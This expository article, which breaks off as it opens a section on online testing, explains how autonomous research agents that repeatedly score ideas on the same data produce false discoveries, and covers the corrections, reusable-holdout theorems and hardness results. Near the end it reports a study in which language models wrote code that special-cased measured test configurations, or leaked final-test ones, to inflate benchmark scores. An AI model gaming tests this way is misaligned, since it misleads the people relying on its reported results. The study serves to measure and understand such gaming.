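# Controlling false discoveries when autonomous research agents repeatedly query the same data

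## Why testing many ideas on one dataset produces false findings

A false discovery is a reported effect that does not exist. A drug can appear to work because the patients who took it happened to recover, and a change to a computer model can appear to improve it because the test questions happened to suit the new version. Every statistical test carries some risk of this error, and the chance of making it at least once grows as a researcher tests more ideas on the same data. Statisticians have long had corrections for this, but most assume that the researcher chose the ideas before looking at the data.

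Research agents routinely break that assumption. A research agent is an AI system that proposes hypotheses or model changes, tests them, and uses the results to choose its next step. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, imagines such a system testing two thousand hypotheses overnight. Even if all of them are false, about a hundred will look significant by chance at the conventional threshold of 0.05. Several families of methods aim to limit such false findings by adding noise to the answers an agent gets from protected data, giving it a budget of allowed errors, or restricting what it learns from each test. Each method's guarantee depends on certain conditions, and an agent can violate some of them without anyone noticing.

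### The loop of a research agent

*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), defines such an agent as any system built on a large language model that carries out at least one stage of research and selects its own next action within that stage. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) describe giving a single language model sole charge of designing an image-recognition network. On each pass, the agent reads its research log, proposes one change with a written reason, edits the code, logs the plan and submits one training job. When the job ends, the agent compares the score with the best so far. If the score is higher, the changed version becomes the new baseline. If not, the agent reverts the change. In ten weeks, the agent worked through roughly a hundred hypotheses and about 150 jobs.

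This keep-or-revert rule has no significance threshold. A change that makes no difference has about an even chance of beating the baseline in the first comparison, and later wins become harder only because keeping lucky results raises the score to beat.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) formalize the same loop in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. The agent has a training set, from which each model learns, and a separate validation set of n examples. At step t it edits the training script, trains a model, scores it on the validation set, and uses the score to guide step t + 1. After T steps it reports its best model and that model's score. The user wants to know the population value, which is the model's average performance over all the cases from which the data came. The validation score only estimates that value from n cases, and after T rounds of adjustment the estimate can drift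 far from it.

A validation set used in this way is a holdout, which is data kept apart from training and used to check results. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains that a holdout score is trustworthy only if the model is independent of the holdout. The first model in the loop is independent. Once the agent changes a model because of a holdout score, the next model depends on the holdout, so its score is no longer guaranteed to be trustworthy.

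### Null hypotheses, p-values and error rates

The null hypothesis is the claim that there is no effect or no improvement. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one seen. An analyst who reports every result with p below 0.05 therefore accepts a 5% chance of a false positive each time the null hypothesis is true. Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect. Researchers commonly plan for a power of 80%, according to *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014).

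Statisticians use two error rates for a set of tests. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of making at least one false discovery in the set. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported discoveries that are false. If R is the number of discoveries and V is the number of false ones, the FDR is the expected value of V / max(R, 1), where the maximum avoids dividing by zero when there are no discoveries.

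The family-wise error rate (FWER), the chance of at least one false positive, rises quickly with the number of tests. If an agent runs twenty independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 and every null hypothesis is true, the chance of no false positives is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the FWER is about 64%. With a hundred tests, it exceeds 99%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Running the twenty tests at 0.0025 each brings the FWER back under 5%, but it reduces power because real effects must also meet the stricter threshold.

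The FDR depends on how many of the tested ideas are true, which the FWER calculation leaves out. Colquhoun works through an example of 1,000 tests in which 100 effects are real, the power is 80% and the significance threshold is 0.05.

| | Reported as a finding | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No effect | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 findings, 45 are false, which is 36%. This happens even though the 5% threshold works as intended, giving false positives in 45 of the 900 tests where there is no real effect. When half the effects are real, the false share drops to 6%. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* keeps the original share of real effects but lowers the power to 30%, which makes 60% of the findings false.

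Colquhoun applied this reasoning to a single test. *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)* (Colquhoun, 2015) concedes that "false discovery rate" may have been a confusing name, because the literature on multiple tests uses the term in a different context. The arithmetic still applies to a long search, where the false share of findings can rise as good ideas become rarer. In Safdar and Saadeldin's run, one early hypothesis produced roughly 80% of the total accuracy gain on a small image benchmark, and several dozen later hypotheses brought little progress. If the share of good ideas falls from 10% to 1% while the threshold and the power stay the same, the false share of the findings rises from 36% to 86%.

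The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard method for controlling the false discovery rate (FDR), needs all the p-values before it can determine which results are significant. An agent tests hypotheses one at a time and needs each result before it proposes the next idea. Other procedures handle this case by allocating part of an error budget to each test and updating the budget as testing proceeds.

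### Selection, repetition and adaptive dependence

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study systems that repeatedly decide whether to replace their current version with a candidate. They call the replacement a promotion, and a promotion is false if the candidate is no better than the current version on the population. They trace false promotions to selection, repetition and adaptive dependence.

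Selection means reporting the best of several candidates, and it biases the reported score upward even when every test is run correctly. If eight equally good candidates are each scored on a separate random sample, their scores will differ by chance. On average, the highest will be about 1.4 standard errors above the true value, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in one score. Reporting only results that pass a significance threshold has a similar effect. When Colquhoun simulated experiments with a true effect of 1.0, those that reached significance showed an average effect of 1.14.

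Repetition causes the problem seen in the twenty tests, where each additional test makes at least one false finding more likely. Sun and colleagues point out that selection and repetition would both arise even if every round used fresh data, and that corrections based on the number of tests address both. An agent that compares eight candidates in each of fifty rounds makes 400 comparisons, and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/400 accounts for all of them.

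Adaptive dependence means that earlier results on the same data shape the later hypotheses. Counting the tests does not control false findings in this case, and Feldman (2015) gives an example small enough to check in a spreadsheet. Feldman filled a table with random numbers representing how much of 50 different foods each of 100 students eats, then added a column of random grades, so no food had any real relation to the grades. He picked the three foods that correlated most strongly with the grades and ran a regression (a standard test of whether the three together predict the outcome) on the same 100 students. The regression returned p = 0.00009.

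A careful analyst might correct for every test in the record. The 50 correlations and one regression make 51 tests, so the threshold becomes 0.05/51, or about 0.001. The false finding still passes by a factor of ten, because the correction treats the regression as one of 51 tests fixed in advance. The analyst could have ended up running any of 19,600 three-food regressions, and using the data to choose the foods favoured one with an unusually low p-value. Correcting for all 19,600 would lower the threshold to about 0.0000026, which the result does not meet. The relevant count therefore includes tests the analyst would have run if the data had been different, and a list of completed tests omits those. Statisticians call this effect Freedman's paradox. Testing the same three foods on a hundred new students would restore the ordinary meaning of the p-value, because the new students' data played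 no part in choosing the foods.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a version in which the error can be calculated. The data consist of n records with d attributes, all pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each attribute, the analyst asks whether its sample average is above or below zero. The analyst then builds a score that adds the attributes with positive averages, subtracts those with negative averages and divides the result by √d. The true average of this score is zero, but its expected average in the sample is √(2/π) × √(d/n).

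With 100 records and 100 attributes this comes to 0.80, while the standard error of a score fixed in advance would be 0.1. After 101 questions, the analyst has a result eight standard errors from the truth. Each attribute missed zero by only about 0.08, a harmless amount, but the last question combined the attributes so that all hundred errors added in the same direction. If the analyst had fixed all 101 questions beforehand, the chance of any answer being off by more than about 0.35 would have been less than 5%.

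One could again correct for every possible analysis, here all 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign the signs. With a Bonferroni correction, significance would then require an effect of nearly twelve standard errors, and most real results would fail along with the false one. Dwork and colleagues regard this kind of correction as often impractical in complicated analyses, so they turned to controlling the answers instead.

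An agent does something close to this when it keeps the changes that scored well, combines them and scores the combination on the same data. The harm may be smaller in practice, because the example is built to accumulate noise, whereas ideas about models often work for real reasons. Bertran and colleagues also note that heavily reused machine-learning benchmarks have shown surprisingly little overfitting.

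### One test, chosen by the data

Both examples involve many queries, but Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that an analyst can go wrong in the same way with a single test. An honest researcher looks at the data, makes sensible choices about exclusions, groupings and comparisons, and runs one test, but would have made different, equally sensible choices had the data looked different. They distinguished this from fishing, in which a researcher runs test after test and reports the best result. In their notation, y is the data, φ the set of analysis choices and T the test statistic. In a preregistered study, the researcher fixes φ in advance and computes T(y; φ). In the case Gelman and Loken describe, the choices depend on the data, so the researcher computes T(y; φ(y)).

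"The Garden of Forking Paths" gives the example of a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its questions concern health care or the military. The researcher expects context to matter. A pattern found only among men would fit this hypothesis, because men may be more ideological, but so would one found only among women, because women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher can also include or exclude independents and split a seven-point scale of party identification in several ways. One scientific hypothesis therefore corresponds to many statistical ones, and a researcher who tests only the most promising has still let the data choose it. The analyses nobody ran matter because a p-value describes hypothetical repetitions of the study, so it depends on what the researcher would have done in them.

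Even experts can analyse the same data in many different ways. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a 2018 project in which 29 teams used the same soccer data to test whether referees give more red cards to players of colour. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference.

*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) disputes this argument. It holds that forking paths raise the error rate only for a joint null hypothesis, which the researcher would reject if any of the possible tests came out significant. A researcher who draws a conclusion only about the one test actually run keeps the error rate of that test. This is correct for a test considered by itself. Feldman's three-food regression would give a false positive 5% of the time if it were run in every repetition of the study. But researchers would run and publish it only when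 those three foods happened to correlate with the grades, and in those cases the error rate is far higher. A reader who sees only what an agent chose to report needs this higher rate. Besides, an agent's report usually amounts to a joint claim that the search found something.

### What changes when the analyst is an agent

These problems predate agents, but the most obvious difference with agents is that they run many more tests. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on the training of a small language model for two days, and that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. That count is weak evidence by itself, since 700 tests of worthless ideas at a 0.05 significance threshold would produce about 35 apparent successes. The better evidence is that a larger model trained 11% faster when Karpathy applied the same 20 changes to it. Runs like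 this need little attention or money. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), the instructions forbid the agent to pause to ask whether to continue, a typical run lasts 50 to 200 iterations, and three months of a $100 subscription would cover repeating the experiments that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Agents also work in parallel. In *Athanor* (2026), a system for improving language models after their initial training, each agent on a team reads its teammates' measurements as well as its own before acting, so one agent's result on a dataset shapes another's next hypothesis about it. Counting errors separately for each agent would miss both the extra tests and the dependence between them.

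When rerunning an analysis takes little effort, researchers can try more of the many reasonable ways to analyze a dataset (the "garden of forking paths"), which makes a false finding more likely. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that the effort needed for one more analysis is approaching zero. They had two agents reach opposite conclusions about vitamin D and depression from the same health survey, with p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855. They add that trying to refute a finding has become just as easy, so it is harder to excuse a paper that doesn't report such attempts.

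Agents can also make the statistician's job easier, because they can log everything they do. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent had to record each hypothesis before testing it, and its log kept the rejected ones, so the number of tests is known. In practice, much of this evidence stays private. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had publicly released code, but only 38% had publicly released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A log of tests can also omit choices made within each test. Balaji and colleagues call a choice a "silent decision" if it appears in an analysis's code but not in its write-up.

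Agents can also be reset, and Bertran and colleagues note that a fresh agent retains nothing from an earlier run except what its prompt contains, whereas a human scientist cannot forget a holdout score. Investigators can therefore control exactly how much a second agent learns from the first one's exploration. In principle, they could also rerun an agent on data with shuffled outcomes to see which analyses it chooses when there is no real effect to find. Gelman and Loken could only guess what the psychologists they discussed would have done with other data. However, a reset does not erase what the underlying model learned in training, so if its training data included a public dataset, every fresh agent will still be familiar with it.

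## Theorems on answering adaptive questions from a reused holdout

An analyst can safely use a holdout to answer many questions, choosing each after seeing the earlier answers, if a program between the analyst and the data limits what each answer reveals. Since 2014, computer scientists have worked out how many questions a dataset of a given size can support this way and how much the protection reduces accuracy. Their guarantees hold for every possible analyst, which suits research agents because their reasons for choosing the next question are hard to inspect. However, the guarantees must therefore also allow for an analyst who is deliberately looking for wrong answers.

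### The statistical-query model

*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) sets out the model behind most of these theorems. The population is a probability distribution P over possible records, and the dataset x contains n independent draws from P. A statistical query is a function φ that assigns each record a number between 0 and 1. Its true answer, φ(P), is the average of φ over the population, and its empirical answer, φ(x), is the average over the n records. A classifier's accuracy fits this form, with φ equal to 1 for records it labels correctly and 0 for the others. Disease prevalence and the steps of many learning algorithms also fit.

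The analyst cannot access the dataset directly. In round i, the analyst submits a query φᵢ, which may depend on every earlier answer, and a program called a mechanism returns an answer aᵢ. The error after k rounds is the largest gap |aᵢ − φᵢ(P)|, where P is the population. A mechanism is (α, β)-accurate if, for every population and every analyst, this error is at most α with probability at least 1 − β.

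A research agent makes one such query each time it scores a model on a validation set, so k is the number of scores it has read, including any that other agents obtained on the same data and shared with it.

### How a majority vote defeats exact answers

The obvious mechanism returns the exact empirical answer. A holdout of 10,000 records whose labels are coin flips, together with 1,000 predictors that also guess at random, can show how it fails. Every predictor has a true accuracy of 50%, and so does every combination of them. On the holdout, chance moves each measured accuracy about half a percentage point above or below 50%.

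The analyst asks for the holdout accuracy of each of 1,000 predictors, keeps those that beat 50% and reverses the rest, so one that scored 49.6% now scores 50.4%. The average predictor then scores about 50.4%. In the last query, the analyst asks for the accuracy of a majority vote among all 1,000.

On a typical holdout record, right votes now outnumber wrong ones by 8 on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. The margin is approximately normal, so the majority is right with probability Φ(8/32), or about 60%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The exact mechanism therefore returns an accuracy of 60% for a vote whose true accuracy is 50%. In general the measured accuracy is Φ(√(2k/πn)), which reaches 79% with 10,000 predictors. Smith describes a milder version in which the analyst drops the losing predictors instead of reversing them, and gives the measured accuracy as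 55% when k is a tenth of n and 67% when k equals n.

The analyst used only one bit from each of the first 1,000 answers, namely whether the score was above 50%. A mechanism that replied only "above" or "below" would have been just as vulnerable until the final question. An agent that keeps or reverts each change gets a similar bit from every experiment.

If the answers have unlimited precision, two queries are enough to get a badly wrong answer. In another of Smith's examples, the analyst designs the first query so that the low-order digits of its average encode every record in the dataset. The second query equals 1 on exactly those records and 0 on all others, so its empirical answer is 1 while its true answer is close to 0. Nobody would ask such a question in good faith, but the example shows that the harm depends on how much the earlier answers reveal about the particular records in the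 dataset. A mechanism can therefore prevent it by revealing less.

### Error rates with and without noise

Exact answers computed on a holdout of n records have a worst error of about √(log k / n) when the analyst fixes all k questions in advance, but about √(k/n) when the analyst chooses questions based on earlier answers. The analyst could instead split the holdout into k parts and use each part once, but with 1,000 questions and 10,000 records, that would leave ten records per question.

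Dwork and colleagues found that adding random noise to every answer does much better than giving exact answers. In their first analysis, answering k questions with an error of α required a dataset whose size grows as √k/α^2.5. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) improved this to √k/α², up to logarithmic factors, which corresponds to an error of about k^(1/4)/√n for a dataset of size n. Asking a hundred times as many questions at the same error therefore takes ten times as much data with noise, compared with a hundred times as much with exact answers.

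For n = 10,000, with natural logarithms and every constant set to 1, the three rates come to:

| Questions (k) | Fixed in advance, exact answers | Adaptive, exact answers | Adaptive, noisy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.32 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.037 | no useful limit | 0.32 |

An error of 0.01 is one percentage point of accuracy. The table shows how the errors grow, but the proven error bounds are larger than its figures because they include constants and logarithmic factors. The majority vote produced an error of 0.10 with 1,000 questions, about a third of the table's figure, and its error grows at the same rate.

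Noise reduces the worst-case error at 1,000 questions from 32 points to under 6. If an agent is looking for improvements of half a point, an uncertainty of 6 points would still hide nearly all of them.

The error also depends on how often the analyst adapts. If the questions come in r batches, and no question depends on answers from its own batch, a mechanism from Dwork and colleagues has an error of about √(r log k / n). The majority vote takes only two batches, the 1,000 predictors and then the vote. At 1,000 questions and assuming equal constants, this rate beats plain noise only with four or fewer batches, so the mechanism suits an agent that plans large sets of experiments in parallel better than one that reads each result before choosing the next. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) describes a way to derive an upper bound on r from an analysis's code before running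 it. That could work for a fixed script, but a language-model agent's future choices are not written out in code.

### Why differential privacy implies generalization

The noise works because it makes the mechanism differentially private. Cryptographers introduced differential privacy to protect the people whose records make up a dataset, and *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (2026) describes it as the accepted standard for that purpose twenty years later. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

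Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, swapping one record barely changes the probability of any output. Statistical validity does not depend on whether the records describe people.

Bassily and colleagues prove in four steps that differential privacy implies generalization, meaning that results on the dataset also hold in the population. Let W be the process, mechanism and analyst together, that takes the dataset x and outputs the analyst's next query q. Suppose W is (ε, δ)-differentially private.

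1. The empirical answer q(x) is the average of q(x₁), …, q(xₙ). Pick one record, xᵢ. It may have influenced the choice of q, in which case q(xᵢ) may be unrepresentative.
2. Draw a new record from the population, put it in the place of xᵢ and run W on the altered dataset. Because only one record has changed, the expected value of q(xᵢ) in the original run is at most e^ε times its expected value in the altered run, plus δ.
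3. In the altered run, xᵢ had no influence on q. It is fresh data for that query, so the expected value of q(xᵢ) equals the expected value of q(P).
4. Average over all n records and repeat the argument in the opposite direction. The expected values of q(x) and q(P) then differ by at most e^ε − 1 + δ.

For example, with ε = 0.05 and a negligible δ, the query's average on the dataset overstates or understates its population average by at most 5.1 percentage points in expectation.

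The argument does not depend on how the analyst thinks, because anything computed only from differentially private outputs is equally private (the post-processing property). An analyst who sees only private answers can therefore produce only private queries, whatever the strategy. Repeated queries weaken the privacy guarantee only modestly. If each of k answers is ε-private, the whole sequence is private with a parameter of roughly ε√k, even when the analyst chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers.

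The four steps cover one query, on average. To cover every query at once, Bassily and colleagues imagine a monitor that has access to the true distribution, reads the whole exchange and outputs the query with the largest error. The monitor only processes private answers, so its output is also private and the bound applies to the worst query. Applying the monitor to many independent datasets at once gives a bound that holds with high probability, not just on average. Under the resulting "transfer theorem", if a mechanism is differentially private and its answers are close to the averages on its own dataset, those answers are also close to the population averages.

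The fourth root comes from balancing noise against overfitting, as an example with n = 10,000 records and k = 1,000 answers shows. Swapping one record changes any average by at most 0.0001. If the mechanism adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.056, that change is about 1/560 of the noise, so one answer reveals almost nothing about any one record. Over 1,000 answers the leakage grows by a factor of √1,000, to an ε of roughly 0.056 if one ignores logarithmic factors. The errors from noise and overfitting are therefore about the same size, and their sum is roughly σ + √k/(nσ). Less noise would increase overfitting and more noise would make the answers less accurate. The sum is smallest when σ = k^(1/4)/√n, which is about 0.056 here.

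The majority-vote attack mostly fails against this mechanism. Each predictor's holdout accuracy differs from 50% by about half a point, and the noise is eleven times larger, so the analyst picks the direction that scores above 50% on the holdout only about 53% of the time. The vote then scores about 50.9% on the holdout instead of 60%. The mechanism adds noise to this answer too, so the analyst could not distinguish 50.9% from 55%.

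A laboratory would have to check the proof's assumptions. The records must be independent draws from the population of interest, so repeated measurements of the same patients do not qualify. The analyst must learn about the protected records only through the mechanism. The theorem covers averages and other quantities that one record can barely change, but p-values need separate corrections.

### The reusable holdout, line by line

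Adding noise to every answer is wasteful when most questions would have done no harm. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout that protects only the holdout and reveals its averages only when the training data give a misleading answer. The analyst may use the training set freely. The algorithm takes both datasets, a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, and runs as follows:

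1. Before the first question, draw a random number γ from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak at zero) with scale 2σ. Set the working threshold to T + γ.
2. When a query arrives, check the budget. If it is below 1, return no answer.
3. Otherwise, compute the query's average on the training set and on the holdout, and draw new noise η with scale 4σ.
4. If the two averages differ by no more than the working threshold plus η, return the training average. The budget stays the same.
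5. If they differ by more, return the holdout average plus new noise with scale σ. Subtract 1 from the budget and draw a new γ for the working threshold.

Suppose T is 4 percentage points and the budget is 50. An agent submits a model that scores 82% on the training set and 80.5% on the holdout. The gap is 1.5 points, so unless the noise is unusually large, the agent gets back 82%. It could have calculated that score itself, so it learns only that the holdout score is close to the training score. The next model scores 95% on the training set and 81% on the holdout. This time the agent receives 81% with a little noise, perhaps 80.6%, and the budget falls to 49.

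The threshold must be noisy because each comparison reveals a bit about the holdout, and the majority vote shows how an analyst can exploit exact bits. Swapping one holdout record changes every gap by at most 1/n. Because the algorithm reuses one γ until the next large gap, a shift of 1/n in the shared threshold would offset that change for all the small-gap questions together. A long run of agreements therefore loses no more privacy than a short one.

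The budget counts only the questions on which the gap exceeds the noisy threshold, which are those where the algorithm discloses a holdout average. The number of questions can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of large gaps grows more slowly than n². Once the budget is used up, Thresholdout stops answering questions, even those on which the training set and the holdout agree perfectly, and the laboratory needs a new holdout. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) analyses a similar arrangement for benchmarks, with a fixed threshold and a cap on the number of positive reports.

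The formal guarantee is for a tolerance τ chosen in advance, with T = 3τ/4 and σ = τ/(96 ln(4m/β)). With probability at least 1 − β, all answers to m questions are within τ of the truth until B questions have had training averages more than τ/2 from the truth. The constants in the proof make the holdout required for this guarantee very large. For a tolerance of 10 percentage points, 1,000 questions, 95% confidence and B = 1, the formulas require about 1.7 million holdout records. If the analyst had fixed the same 1,000 questions in advance, about 530 records would have been enough.

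This theorem therefore gives no formal protection to a holdout of 10,000 records, even with a tolerance too loose to be useful to most machine-learning researchers. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that the values in the proof are not meant to be used directly, and they ran their simulation with a smaller threshold than the proof needs. Evidence that the algorithm works on holdouts of ordinary size has to come from such simulations.

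A research agent that trains large neural networks may use up the budget quickly. These networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, so the training score may exceed the holdout score by far more than T for every model the agent submits. Each question would then use one unit of budget, and 50 units would last for 50 experiments. The theorem doesn't require the first estimate to come from the training set, so a laboratory could compute it on an ordinary validation set and keep the protected holdout for checking that estimate. Another version of the method deducts from the budget only when the first estimate is too high.

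The other difficulty is limited resolution. A returned training average confirms only that the gap is below about T. If T is 4 points, the agent cannot use Thresholdout to confirm that a change improved accuracy by half a point, and many of the improvements such agents report are about that size.

### Limits on every efficient mechanism

Adding noise to the answers allows on the order of n² adaptive questions before the answers become useless. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved the first limit for any efficient mechanism, at about n³ questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to order n², which matches what noise achieves apart from logarithmic factors.

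The theorem concerns mechanisms that run in time polynomial in n and the number of attributes, d. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptographers believe they do, and ordinary encryption depends on them. The data must also have enough attributes that 2^d grows faster than any polynomial in n, because a mechanism can answer every question if its dataset contains nearly every possible record many times. The analyst in the proof knows the population distribution exactly but knows nothing about which records the mechanism holds.

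The attack reconstructs the dataset with a code that film distributors could use against piracy. A distributor puts a different pattern of watermarks in each customer's copy, and when a pirated copy appears, the distributor can use its watermarks to identify the customers who leaked it. In the proof, the possible records correspond to the customers. Each query assigns a value to every possible record, and any mechanism that answers accurately from its sample gives answers that correlate with the values of the records it holds. The analyst adds up these correlations and identifies the records one after another. Hardt and Ullman needed roughly n² queries for each record, while Steinke and Ullman's improved code recovers all the records with on the order of n² queries in total. The analyst then asks a question on which the recovered records are unrepresentative, and the mechanism gives a wrong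 answer.

A mechanism could evade the attack by using a query's values on records outside its sample to compute the population answer directly. To prevent this, the analyst encrypts the query's value on each possible record with a secret key that is unique to that record and included in it. The mechanism has only the keys in its sample, so it can decrypt the query's values only for those records.

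Dwork and colleagues showed that a mechanism with unlimited computing time can answer more questions, a number exponential in n. Its running time grows with the number of possible records, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 yes-or-no attributes. Even with unlimited computing time, a mechanism fails when the number of attributes is of order n². Hardt and Ullman give genetic studies as a real example, since a study of a rare disease may have data on millions of positions in the genome but only hundreds of patients.

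For n = 10,000, the limit is on the order of 100 million questions. An agent that runs hundreds or thousands of experiments stays far below it, and in that range the theorems leave considerable doubt about how much error adaptivity must add. Smith gives a lower bound of order √k/n on the error of any mechanism, which is 0.003 for k = 1,000 questions with constants set to 1. That is well below the sampling error of 0.026 that arises even when the questions are fixed in advance. For mechanisms whose answers stay close to both the dataset and the population averages, the lower bound is k^(1/4)/√n, the same rate that adding noise achieves. A much better mechanism for a few thousand questions might therefore exist, but its answers would sometimes have to differ from the averages on its own data.

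### Weaker analysts and tighter bounds

The most common objection to the hardness theorems is that they assume an unrealistic analyst. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, observe that someone who already knows the whole population would have little reason to query a sample of it. They divide the adversary into a sampler, who chooses the population and supplies the records, and an analyst, who asks the questions and receives no information from the sampler.

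The limit of order n² still holds after this change, though the proof needs a stronger assumption. The sampler sets up a form of public-key encryption with a single master key. Anyone can use the master key to encrypt a message for a numbered recipient, and only that recipient's secret key can decrypt it. Each record contains a recipient's number, that recipient's secret key and the master key. Because the master key is the same in every record, the analyst can learn it one bit at a time through ordinary queries. The analyst can then encrypt queries as in the earlier attack, without any prior knowledge of the population.

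Nissim and colleagues also prove that any balanced attack built like the known ones would yield public-key cryptography. No attack of this design can therefore defeat a mechanism with unlimited computing power, and they see some hope that slow mechanisms could do much better against a balanced adversary. For someone with a medical or image dataset, it is more reassuring that the construction is still artificial, since it relies on encryption keys that somebody has planted in the records.

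*Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) restricts how the analyst uses past answers. A state h represents everything the analyst has retained. Each new answer updates h, and h determines the next query. A "progressive" analyst gradually forgets old answers. If two such analysts have different states and receive the same answer, the distance between their states shrinks to at most λ times its previous value, where λ < 1. The error for a progressive analyst is about √(K log k / n), where K is of order log(1/(1−λ)) / log(1/λ) and does not depend on the number of questions. A "conservative" analyst gives most weight to early answers and less and less to new ones. The error in this case is about (K′ log k)^(1/4)/√n, where K′ depends on how fast the weight declines.

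K acts like a number of rounds of adaptivity. It is 1 when λ = 0.5, about 22 when λ = 0.9 and about 460 when λ = 0.99. With 1,000 questions, and assuming the two bounds have equal constants, the bound for a progressive analyst improves on the general bound for noisy answers only when λ is below about 0.74. The analyst must then forget at least a quarter of the past at every step. The improvement becomes substantial only with many more questions. Zrnic and Hardt show that gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, fits their definitions in several settings, which may help explain why it overfits less than its adaptivity would suggest.

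Other work still allowed an arbitrary analyst but reduced the constants in the bounds. In *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2020) replaced the monitor with a simpler argument that involves imagining the dataset redrawn after the mechanism has committed to its answers. Their bounds grow at the same rate but beat data splitting at much smaller sample sizes. In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that worst-case bounds often fail to beat data splitting. They proposed attaching a confidence interval to each answer and checking it against separate data, so that an analyst who has not overfitted gets a narrow interval. This suits agents better than a single worst-case figure because the intervals for a well-behaved run need not be wide enough to cover a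 hostile one.

### Whether a language-model agent resembles the adversary

An agent built on a language model has little in common with the analyst in the hardness proofs, because it does not encrypt its questions or ask 100 million of them, and its data contain no planted keys. It is not a convincing example of a progressive analyst either. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent reads a log of all its earlier experiments before each new one, and even when an agent loses old results from its context, those results still influence it through the code it kept.

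The majority vote is much closer to ordinary practice, since an agent that keeps and combines the changes that scored well does something similar. The effect should be weaker for a real agent, because there are real differences between its candidates, so chance determines fewer of its choices.

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) gives evidence that agents can produce adversarial-looking candidates without being told to. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) tried to speed up programs for graphics processors. In each round a model proposed a new version, and the search kept it only if it scored better on a set of measured configurations. The final test used a configuration that the search never measured. Of 53 programs that became faster on the measured configurations, 16 did not keep the gain on the final test.

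In one task, every measured configuration had a parameter d equal to 2. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for that value and left a slower general path for all others. Measured speed rose eightfold, but speed on the final test, where d was 3, fell to 10% below the starting program's. Gallego attributes nine of the sixteen failures to this kind of tuning to recognizable configurations, two to code that gave wrong results on cases the search had not measured, and three to strategies that suited only the measured data. The other two were harmless because the hardware left no room for improvement.

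Most of these failures are not overfitting in the theorems' sense, because the final test differed in kind from the measured cases, whereas a holdout differs from its population only by chance. The 30% failure rate therefore does not predict how often an agent would overfit a holdout of 10,000 random records. Gallego proves that a loop returning one bit per comparison can inflate a score by order √(k/N) on N test cases if the candidates can recognize individual cases and behave differently on them. In the experiment, selection pressure alone led the models to write programs that recognize their test configurations, but there is much less to recognize in a holdout whose records the agent never sees.

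In the same experiment, the instructions for three tasks accidentally disclosed the final test configuration, and in four cases a model wrote code specifically for it. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the runs, all four special cases disappeared. Adding more noise would not have fixed this problem, because differential privacy limits only what an agent learns through the mechanism. It does not protect against leaks through a task description, a file the agent can open, or a public dataset the model saw in training.

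## Theorems on streams of hypothesis tests: alpha-investing and online FDR control

Adding noise to the answers can keep an agent's estimates close to the truth, but the agent must also decide which results to report as discoveries. It usually has to decide on each result before it has thought of the next hypothesis. Statisticians call this one-at-a-time testing "online". Since 2008 they have developed rules that set the threshold for each test from the outcomes of earlier ones, and have proved that these rules limit the share of discoveries that are false. The rules deal well with the errors that come from running many tests, but they assume that each p-value is valid when it arrives. No threshold can correct a p-value for a hypothesis that the agent chose by looking at the test data.

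### The online problem

Null hypotheses H₁, H₂, … arrive in order, and their total number is unknown. At step t the analyst sets a threshold αₜ, computes the p-value Pₜ, and declares a discovery if Pₜ ≤ αₜ. The decision is final, and αₜ may depend only on earlier outcomes.

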